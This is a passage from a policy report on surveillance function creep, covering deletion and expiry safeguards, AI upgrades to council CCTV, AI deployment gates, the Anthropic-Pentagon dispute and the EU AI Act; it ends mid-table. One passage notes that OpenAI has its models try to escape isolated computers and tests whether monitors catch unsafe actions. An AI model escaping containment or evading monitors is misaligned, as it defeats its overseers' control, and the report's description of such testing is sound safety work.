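An expiry date ends a power unless somebody renews it. Supporters have to make their case again, and opponents know when to object. San Diego's yearly review, for instance, gave its council a scheduled chance to switch off the plate readers.

Singapore's law requires the authorities to stop collecting contact-tracing data once the pandemic is over and to delete what they have "as soon as practicable". This is more flexible than a fixed date, which might fall during a new wave of infections. But pandemics rarely end on a particular day, so somebody has to declare this one over, and a government that finds the system useful may delay doing so. Britain's wartime identity card also had no fixed end date, and ministers abolished it more than six years after the war ended.

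*Deletion* protects people even if the law later changes, because police can't use a new power to search records that no longer exist. The federal police couldn't tell parliament how many plates their rented readers had recorded, because the devices had already deleted most of the records. The retention period limits how far back an investigator can look. At 50,000 vehicles a day, a camera that keeps records for ten days holds 500,000 sightings, and one that keeps them for a year holds more than 18 million.

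Exceptions can considerably weaken a deletion rule. According to a Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen document, German toll data must usually be deleted once a vehicle has passed the control gantry. But the research service noted in 2005 that the law allowed some data to be kept for three to six years to run the system and check payments. Stray copies can also weaken a deletion rule, as in the Medicaid case.

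*Physical removal* makes coercive use expensive again. In the earlier example, taking out the plate readers would make chasing unpaid fines cost the town more than it was worth. Switching them off achieves less, because an operator may be able to switch them on again. Removal is hard to justify when it would also end a service as useful as a toll system. It works best where the added function is separate from the original one, as with a camera that a technician can take off a streetlight without touching the lamp.

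### Why are safeguards rolled back?

In Verfassungsblog, Naarttijärvi describes a recurring pattern in how limits in Swedish surveillance law weaken. Parliament accepts a new power because it comes with strict limits. Officials later find the power less effective than they had hoped, and they blame the limits.

Under a 2007 law, Sweden's security service could monitor someone in advance only if it had "particular reasons to assume" that the person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found this test hard to meet because evidence of a future crime is scarce and, where it exists, usually justifies an ordinary criminal investigation instead. In 2015 the test was lowered to a "significant risk", with an even lower standard for people linked to a dangerous organisation.

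The limits on signals intelligence weakened in a similar way. When the police gained the right to direct this work in 2013, the rules barred them from receiving intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation. The government later objected that reports might have to stop just as a suspected terrorist plot became serious enough to investigate. It lifted the ban in 2019, and a narrower rule now prevents the police from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. The objection was reasonable, which helps to explain why rollbacks succeed. Any limit is likely to obstruct something useful eventually, and few people outside the government follow the technical details.

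Old exceptions can also become precedents. In the late 1980s, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, a Swedish committee said that extending surveillance beyond a few foreigners awaiting deportation was "out of the question". Two decades later, the government cited the rules for that group as proof that its wider proposal was nothing new. But court rulings can strengthen safeguards. In 2019, following a judgment by the EU's highest court, Sweden moved the power to approve requests for communications metadata from the police to prosecutors.

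The German toll ban has been harder to weaken, perhaps because it is so simple. It has no threshold that an evaluation could find too high and no list of crimes that a minister could lengthen, so anyone who wants the data must openly ask parliament to abandon the original commitment. Singapore's law would be easier to widen, by adding an eighth category to its seven. The drawback of an absolute ban is that it applies even when toll records might identify a murderer. The German police might also have pressed harder for the data if they had not been able to rent readers.

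| Safeguard | Who can undo it? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise, as in Singapore | Anyone with a legal power to demand the data | At once |
| General purpose limitation | An authority that qualifies for an exception, or a parliament that creates one | At once under an existing exception |
| Specific ban in a statute, as for German tolls | Parliament | In one sitting under an urgent procedure like Singapore's, though the German ban has lasted since 2004 |
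| Data kept on phones, as in exposure notification | Google and Apple, or a government that can compel them | With a software update, but only for recent contacts |
| Expiry date | The body that can renew the power | With one vote before the deadline |
| Deletion | Nobody, once every copy has gone | Never for old data, but new collection can start as soon as the rule changes |
| Physical removal | Whoever will pay for a new system | As long as it takes to fund and install one |

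## What does AI change?

Several of these safeguards work because a new use requires new equipment, or more staff time than an authority will pay for. AI software reduces both needs. It can add functions to cameras a city already owns and search footage that nobody had time to watch. AI assistants also collect a new kind of record, because people confide in them and let them use their email and shopping accounts.

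### New functions on old cameras

In July 2024, a councillor in the west London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham asked whether the council's own CCTV network would use face recognition. FulhamSW6's *Facial Recognition Ruled Out for Local CCTV Network* (2024) reports that Neil Thurlow, the director of public protection, answered "No". Fourteen months later, the council announced live face recognition at ten busy places.

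Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *New CCTV technology to help Met Police fight crime* (2025) describes a plan costing £3.2 million over three years. The council will install 20 new cameras for face recognition and upgrade 500 existing cameras with software that can follow a suspect across the borough, detect weapons and search thousands of hours of footage in seconds. According to Big Brother Watch's *Council plans to wire AI surveillance into 500 CCTV cameras* (2026), the functions under consideration range from detecting that someone has slipped and fallen to flagging "aggressive" behaviour. The same upgrade can therefore add both a function that helps people and one that treats them as suspects.

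Hammersmith and Fulham said in August 2026 that its face recognition cameras were not yet working. In the north of England, Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found the function already enabled on 193 council cameras in North Tyneside and 130 in Preston. These cameras often come with several AI functions, and the buyer chooses which to switch on. Some councils have left face recognition off.

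Preston's council says only one of its cameras has a watchlist, the set of faces the software looks for. That camera is in the One Stop Shop, where residents go for help with benefits, and it looks for people banned from the town hall. The council would presumably need little more than another list to look for other people on its other cameras.

North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Its cameras are new, but the old system was wearing out and the council would have had to pay for some kind of replacement anyway. Face recognition came with that routine replacement. The council put the initial investment at around £300,000 for more than 200 cameras, less than the cost of replacing the old system.

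North Tyneside Council announced the cameras without mentioning face recognition, though its *CCTV privacy notice* lists both face recognition and biometric data. Neither North Tyneside nor Preston consulted the public first. As in London in 2015, information about the change was available, but residents could have missed it.

Councils installed these networks to deal with crime and anti-social behaviour, so they do not meet the first test for function creep. They are still evidence of what it costs to add a function, and the same kind of software can run on cameras installed for other reasons. SecurityInfoWatch's *3xLOGIC Launches VIGIL 13.5 with AI Bridge and Face Recognition* (2026) describes a product that adds face recognition to existing camera systems without replacing them. San Diego's first streetlight cameras could not recognise faces, but a city buying similar cameras today should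 not assume that limit will last.

In November 2026 the British policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised to set legal limits on live face recognition by the police. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes her as saying that she would not expect it to be used on someone with an unpaid parking fine. That limit needs to be in law because, when looking for one more person costs almost nothing, even a parking fine can be worth pursuing. Jones was talking about cameras that the police operate, but councils have their own. Peters (2026), in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*, reports that English councils are themselves asking for more rules.

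### When one supplier refuses

Flock Safety, the license plate reader company, has promised not to add face recognition to its devices. In May 2026, a video analysis company called VIDIZMO emailed the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, to offer a platform that would combine Flock's data with body camera footage and let investigators search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds".

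So far this is only a sales pitch. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition*, reports that the Johnson City police did not take a call with VIDIZMO. The company's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, said it had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the tool to export the footage, although it advertises the capability online. The offer therefore fails the second test for function creep, which requires a coercive use to have happened.

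Even so, the pitch shows that Flock's promise covers the company's devices but not what customers do with the footage. Khan said that a police force could import clips it had exported under its own authorised access, and that Flock had not been involved or informed. Flock could try to restrict exports, but the police need to export clips to use them as evidence. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Finds a Way*, concludes that "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". A law or contract that forbids the police to run any company's face recognition software on this footage would also cover software from the next supplier.

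Finding another supplier is easy partly because the underlying research is public and widely shared. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced three decades of papers from the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Among papers cited in patents, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The study identified surveillance patents by keyword, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. But the work came from across the field, so a refusal by a few companies or universities would not have stopped it.

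Developers of general AI models face the same problem. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that the company lost its government contract over the dispute. Its competitor OpenAI also made a deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI researcher wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that both sides understood OpenAI's models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing commercially available information.

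If that understanding is correct, the second supplier has kept much the same limit as the first, so competition does not always remove a restriction. But outsiders can't easily check whether it is correct. The same researcher pointed out that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach if Edward Snowden had not leaked its documents.

### Searching what nobody had time to watch

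Most CCTV footage used to be deleted without anyone watching it. To find something, the police needed to know roughly when and where to look. North Tyneside Council says that Northumbria Police can now request footage without exact times or dates, because the system can find a person or vehicle from a description. The police can therefore search for a person without starting from a particular event.

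*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) compares the cost of having people label every item with the cost of having AI do it, which indicates roughly how much labour AI replaces. The figures date from 2022.

| Method | Video from 100 cameras for a month | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human labellers | $630 million | $320 million |
| Commercial AI service | $18 million | $300,000 |
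| AI model on rented computers | $380,000 | $59 |

Kang concluded that the AI methods were still too expensive for most organisations to use at large scale. The cheapest figure for text assumed that an organisation could run a model as good as GPT-4 on rented computers, which nobody could do at the time. Downloadable models have since overtaken GPT-4, and companies now sell video search by subscription.

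Suppose the police want to find a man in a red jacket who passed one of 100 cameras at some point during a day. The cameras have recorded 2,400 hours of video. Without AI, an officer would need 300 hours to watch it at eight times normal speed. At $50 an hour, the rate that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, the search would cost roughly $15,000.

VIDIZMO's email quoted prices starting at $127 per user per month, according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026). If the software returns 200 possible clips and the officer spends a minute on each, checking them costs about $167. Even counting the whole month's subscription toward this one search, the total is $294, about 2% of the cost of watching the video.

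This assumes that the cameras and storage are already there, that the software finds the man, and that its lowest price covers this much video. The last assumption may be too generous. Kang's cheapest figure for processing comes to about $12,700 a day for 100 cameras. If that assumes 30 frames a second, checking one frame a second would cost about $420. With this charge added, the search would cost a little over $700, still less than 5% of the cost of the officer's viewing time.

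AI lowers *R*, the cost of running a coercive use in the earlier inequality, for text as well as video. An agency with a million stored emails or complaints could previously read only those it had some reason to open, but a model can sort and summarise them all. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points had been impractical and was now trivial. Deleting old records therefore matters more than it did when agencies had no practical way to read most of them.

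Police forces in Britain are already using such tools. At a public meeting in July 2026, North Yorkshire Police described a new tool for rapidly analysing CCTV, according to This is The Coast's *North Yorkshire Police Reassure Public Over New AI Tools*. Since October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police have used face recognition on stored footage to identify repeat offenders in crime hotspots. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026) classes the practice as "untested", so it is too early to say how much crime it prevents.

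### Assistants that hold people's accounts

A camera records where someone went, but a conversation with an AI assistant can also reveal their fears or plans. Some newer assistants, known as personal agents, can act on those plans by sending email or buying things through the user's connected accounts.

Such agents are deployed for convenience, and they share many of the features that made earlier systems reusable. An email company knows whom someone writes to and a shop knows what they buy, but an agent connected to both can combine these records under one account. How much it keeps depends on its design. If the agent's provider stores the conversations, the police may be able to demand them under existing powers, as they did with Google's Location History. An order could in principle cover everyone who asked an assistant about a certain address, much as a geofence warrant covers every phone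 near a crime scene.

People could later come to depend on personal AI agents. At present, someone who loses access to an agent can still write their own emails and do their own shopping. But if shops or public offices began to deal mainly with agents, whoever controlled a person's agent could deny them service. This is only a possibility, so it does not make personal agents a case of function creep.

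Records can also change hands without any request from the police. If a company that runs a chatbot goes bankrupt, a buyer might acquire its users' conversations along with the software. The sale itself would not coerce anyone, and the new owner might treat the chats as the old one did. But a company that users had not confided in would decide what happens to the records, within whatever limits the law imposes. A promise about data therefore protects users better if it also binds a buyer. A change of owner mattered in San Diego, where Ubicquia bought the streetlight technology in 2020 and soon offered the police free footage.

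### Errors, local processing and audits

AI's mistakes can make a coercive use too troublesome to continue. Liberty Investigates reported that a Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused its face recognition in August 2026 after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting.

False alarms add up when many cameras search for many people. If each of North Tyneside's 193 cameras saw 1,000 faces a day and software compared each face with a watchlist of 50 people, it would make 9.65 million comparisons a day. At the earlier example's error rate of one in 100,000, it would raise about 97 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to check each one. The council could reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the software would then miss more people on the watchlist.

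Checking the software's matches offsets some of the labour it saves. Hammersmith and Fulham says that trained operators will verify every match before the police act. An authority that cares little about stopping the wrong person can skip this step, so the risk of errors limits careful authorities more than careless ones. Kang adds that AI can fail silently, for example by missing cars in bad weather. Officers may then wrongly conclude that a car was never there.

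Processing images on the device can reduce the amount of data that anyone else holds. Jadhav (2026), in *Vsblty brings facial recognition to four-camera edge AI platform*, describes a system that recognises faces and detects licence plates on four cameras without sending the video to a cloud service. A court or hacker would find less on the supplier's servers. But the device can still alert its owner when someone on a watchlist walks past. With exposure notification, the phone belonged to the person whose contacts it recorded, whereas this device belongs to whoever is watching. Local processing may also remove a safeguard, because a supplier that never handles the video is less likely to notice misuse and cut off the service.

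AI can also hide faces. North Tyneside Council says its system can blur them while staff watch live images, and that it blocks views of private homes. Whether the blurring protects people depends on who can turn it off.

The same fall in labour costs could help the public watch the police. San Diego's officers made more than 244,000 licence plate searches in 2025, and the city's weekly audits checked only that each search had a valid number. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. A model could read the stated reason for every search and compare it with the case file.

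Such an audit needs complete logs and an auditor who does not answer to the police. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to VIDIZMO's chief executive, users must enter a case number and the software records their actions, but a log is useful only if someone outside the department can read it. Officers may also write vaguer reasons if they know a model reads them, so it is important to compare those reasons with the case file.

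## What do today's AI deployment gates check?

A deployment gate is a review that a system must pass before someone releases, installs or extends it. San Diego's council conducted such a review in December 2016, when it approved the new streetlights after a few minutes of discussion. A more careful council might have asked about the cameras, but it could not have assessed police use, which began only in 2018. AI developers, their customers and legislators have since set up gates, mostly to address other dangers. Would any of them catch a system that was harmless when approved but became coercive later?

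### Developers' release reviews

The largest AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a Critical rating for cybersecurity and High ratings for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement.

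OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the live internet and has teams of its models try to break out of their isolated computers. Before employees use the model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse.

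These reviews can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

But surveillance and repression are not among the main harms that OpenAI tests for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the framework's four areas as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Manipulation might cover some state propaganda, but a system that tracked millions of people would probably fall below the threshold, because each person could lose some privacy or freedom without anyone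 dying. The 1,317 red health codes in Henan would have fallen far below it.

There is a good reason to leave surveillance out of a capability test. Few people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, so a tester can check whether a model teaches that rare skill. Surveillance mostly needs ordinary skills, such as recognising a car or matching names across two lists, and a threshold that ruled out models with those skills would rule out nearly every useful model. Testing whether a model behaves as intended doesn't help much either, since a model that sorts a ministry's intercepted emails as instructed is doing what its user intended.

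Some reviews continue after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists testing after deployment among the features that developers' policies share. Blockport reports that OpenAI must update its assessment if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Connecting a model to a city's cameras could count as such an integration, but only if OpenAI knew about it and treated surveillance as a relevant risk. A police force can also start using a released model for a new purpose without changing the model or its release stage.

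### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can forbid a use that no capability test would flag. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

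Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the Defense Department tried to remove suppliers' limits on how it could use AI. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

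The Department of War therefore asked for wider uses about two years after it began using Claude, when dropping it had become inconvenient. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

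The government's main argument is that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a military can't plan reliably if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon had in mind an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. A senior official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

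Anthropic maintained that Claude could not yet be used safely for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal. If the law already forbade everything Anthropic meant by the phrase, the prohibition would barely restrict the department, and "any lawful use" would give it no new power to watch Americans. The two terms differ only where surveillance is legal, or where the parties disagree about whether it is. If Congress or a court later permits more surveillance, a contract for any lawful use will allow it too, while a specific prohibition stays in place until both parties change it.

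Two courts heard the dispute under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its protected speech. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

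On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if it stands. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant a rehearing. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

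### What a usage policy can enforce

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for forbidden uses and cut off a customer, but it has fewer options once the model runs inside the customer's systems. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for Claude. But Anthropic could still influence the model through training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges added that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

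A trained refusal works best when the request reveals the purpose. Asking which phones were near a certain building last night looks much the same whether the user is searching for a missing child or for the organisers of a protest. A contract can allow one purpose and forbid the other, but the developer can't act on a breach until it learns of it. A user who downloads a model can also keep the old version indefinitely and may be able to train the refusals away.

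The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to strongly enforce their restrictions. The majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk by manipulating how its product works, even with "noble intentions", because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, the training that makes a restriction effective also helps the government justify excluding the supplier. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of restrictions a government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the demands and risking the same label.

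Contract restrictions can still catch function creep that release reviews can't, because a prohibition applies whenever the forbidden use begins. But a few people can negotiate the prohibition away in private. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) supports Anthropic's right to refuse but argues that Congress, rather than "closed-door contract negotiations", should set the limits on government surveillance.

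### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts many systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider, normally the system's developer, declares in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If that use is on a list of high-risk uses, the provider has to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and law enforcement, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. The same image software might therefore count as high-risk if a company sells it for identifying strangers, but not if the company sells it for counting them.

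Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. One covers social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. This second condition nearly bans function creep directly. For instance, a city could not use a score based on late library books to move people down the housing queue. But the ban might not cover the red codes in Henan, because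 officials picked the depositors from a list and did not rate their behaviour.

Another ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes.

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack.
- Finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

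The country must first pass a law permitting such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, the police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Moscow's use of metro cameras to find Nikolay Glukhin, whom a court fined for an unannounced protest, would not fit any of the three exceptions.

The Act also addresses repurposing. Any person or organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. That exception gives providers a reason to include such a statement, which could leave the new provider with less information about how the system works.

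### A metro gate under the Act

Suppose a metro in an EU city installs gates that let passengers travel without showing a pass. A passenger taps a card, and the gate compares their face with the photo linked to it. The EU AI Act's high-risk list excludes this one-to-one matching if its only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

Two years later, the police ask the metro to compare every face with a list of wanted people. The gates would now perform biometric identification, so under the Act, whoever changed the gates' purpose would take on a provider's duties once those duties apply. The Act's ban on live face recognition would also forbid the search unless an exception applied.

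But the police could ask for the gates' records without changing how the gates are used. If a log shows that a card passes through the same station at 8:12 each morning, they know where to wait for its owner. The software's purpose has not changed, so the rule on repurposing does not apply. The passenger would have to rely on purpose limitation in data protection law, which has exceptions for investigating crime. Police could also search recorded video for a face. The Act treats this as high-risk and requires approval for searches aimed at a suspect, but it does not ban them outright.

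Sharing number plates, as London does, would probably escape the Act's checks too. A number plate is not biometric data, and simply looking one up isn't on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts systems that an authority uses exclusively for national security. London's police first received bulk data from the congestion charge cameras for that purpose, so the exemption could cover the first step, which makes later ones easier. The system would lose the exemption if the police then used it against ordinary crime, but it would already be running by then.

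### Bills in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three, with a new federal regulator, model evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

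None of the bills appears to require a new review when a customer puts an approved model to a new purpose. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability probably wouldn't apply when a police force deliberately uses a model to search footage of a protest, because the force intended the result. The bills focus on the model and its developer, whereas local ordinances such as San Diego's cover the agency that uses the technology.

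| Gate | What triggers it | Does a change of purpose trigger it again? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release reviews | A move to the next stage, a material change in capability or a riskier integration | Not by itself |
| Contract restriction, as with Anthropic | A use that the contract forbids | Yes, if the contract covers the new use and the developer learns of it |
| EU high-risk rules | An intended purpose on the Act's list | Yes, from December 2027, if the new purpose is on the list |
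| EU ban on social scoring | A score that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment | Yes, if the new use produces such a score |
| EU ban on live face recognition by police | The use itself | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Mainly the development or release of an advanced model | Apparently not |

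## How could a gate take later reuse into account?

In 2016, San Diego's council could have asked for streetlights without cameras, but it had never seen the police use such footage. By 2020 it knew how the police used the cameras, but the city apparently couldn't turn them off without turning off the lights. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

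Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. His main advice was to choose technologies that people can still correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and when nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. Large, expensive projects that depend on specialised infrastructure are the hardest to correct. A city following this advice might rent ten cameras for a year before buying 3,000.

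Collingridge also thought that people could learn from earlier decisions of the same kind, even when they couldn't predict what a particular technology would do. A council that doesn't know what its police will want in ten years can still find out that London's police came to want the congestion charge cameras.

### Reviews after release

Koops proposes that the people responsible for a system regularly assess what it does and discuss possible function creep. Kornweitz, who quotes the proposal, says that if the system's function has changed, they would have to argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do, and make the change more acceptable where necessary. This would create the debate that, by Koops's definition, is missing in function creep. But an operator can usually find some argument for its own decision, so the review needs someone else with the power to reject the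 change.

Regular reviews can also leave a new use unexamined for months. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how cities should govern AI in public space, therefore also proposes a review whenever a system is applied to a new context, population or objective. A city would need separate authorisation before using a system to punish people. Under these rules, a city would need a new review to count cyclists with its parking sensors, and separate authorisation as well to fine those cyclists.

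A system can become dangerous without any change to its software. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a low-risk system can become high-risk because the incentives around it shift. This happened with the American Medicaid records, and a review triggered only by software updates would have missed the change.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) suggests a way to notice such changes. Providers would document a system's technical function, practical use and social role, and regulators would consult all three when judging whether the system had changed substantially. A gate that starts being used to find wanted people may still compare faces in much the same way, but its social role is very different.

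According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act doesn't require organisations that deploy AI agents to anticipate new malicious uses, including those that arise when someone repurposes an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) considers a Chinese identity system through which authorities could trace an agent to the person behind it. To keep tracing from becoming routine surveillance, the paper proposes an independent oversight body with enforcement power, periodic reviews with expiry dates, and public statistics on tracing. It recommends the same protections for the power to shut off a person's agents, including clear rules on who can order a shutdown and how the person can appeal.

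### Limits built into the system

A review can come too late, so other proposals would make the system itself harder to reuse. Fantin and Vogiatzoglou's idea of police software that pauses when a use may be incompatible comes from *Purpose Limitation by Design as a Counter to Function Creep* (Emanuilov, Fantin and colleagues, 2020). The chapter also proposes that developers and police agree before deployment on what the software needs to do. The developers would then restrict which types of data the software accepts, where the data comes from and which crimes the software covers.

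Emanuilov and colleagues propose this because ordinary purpose limitation does little to restrain the police, whose broad mandate to fight crime can justify almost any reuse. They give banking as an example from outside policing. Customers supply data to make payments, and banks then search it for signs of money laundering. They consider the two purposes incompatible, but because the law requires the searches, nobody asks whether each use is necessary and proportionate.

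Sania and colleagues likewise advise developers to assume that governments may repurpose public systems, and to build in technical limits because users can ignore written rules. These limits depend on who controls software updates, because police who can install their own version, or order the supplier to do so, can remove them.

A trained AI model can also be reused. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of volunteer patients. If the recordings and the model are anonymous, EU data protection law doesn't stop the hospital from selling the model to an insurer, which could try it on people who phone for a quote. The law applies once the insurer assesses a particular caller, but people who need insurance may have little choice but to consent. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company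 that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by voice, so there is a market for this kind of use.

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes that developers be allowed to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. They would have to prove what those purposes were. They would also have to register a model with a supervisory authority if it had a high-risk secondary use, however harmless its first purpose. At present, the paper notes, an organisation that wants to reuse personal data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

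The rule would work better for the hospital's model than for a general face recognition model. If a supplier collected photos to "recognise faces", that purpose would cover both opening a door and finding a protester. The rule could also block some good uses, such as tracing contaminated food with a model that a retailer trained on its customers' purchases.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes licensing each deployment rather than each model, and scoring it on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. The same software would need one authorisation for use in a car park and another for use at a demonstration. This matches how function creep happens more closely than the release reviews described earlier, but the regulator would still have to learn about the second deployment.

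### Five questions for a reviewer

The following questions are this report's own synthesis of these proposals and the earlier cases, and are not an established test.

1. What would a coercive user still have to add? The reviewer lists the missing equipment, software, data and staff, and puts a price on each.
2. Who could compel access? The answer should come from the law and the contracts, not from a promise like the one Singapore made about TraceTogether.
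3. Can people do without the system? An alternative counts only if people can use it without losing much time or money.
4. Can someone remove it, and at what cost? This is Collingridge's control cost, including the loss of any service that would stop at the same time.
5. What change triggers a new review? The list should include new purposes, users and owners, and somebody should be able to halt the change until the review ends.

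### A face-scan turnstile

Suppose a company with 2,000 staff wants to replace its office's card gates with gates that check faces. The figures in this example are invented.

With a central database, the company stores a template of every face on a server. The gate uses one-to-many matching to search the server for the person in front of it, so nobody needs a card. Alternatively, the company can write each template to a chip on that person's card and delete its own copy. Staff tap the card, and the gate needs only one-to-one matching to compare the template with the live face. It then erases its copies of both.

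A few years later, the police want an alarm whenever someone on a watchlist of 500 people reaches the gates.

| What the police would still have to add | Ordinary card gates | Face template on the card | Central face database |
|---|---|---|---|
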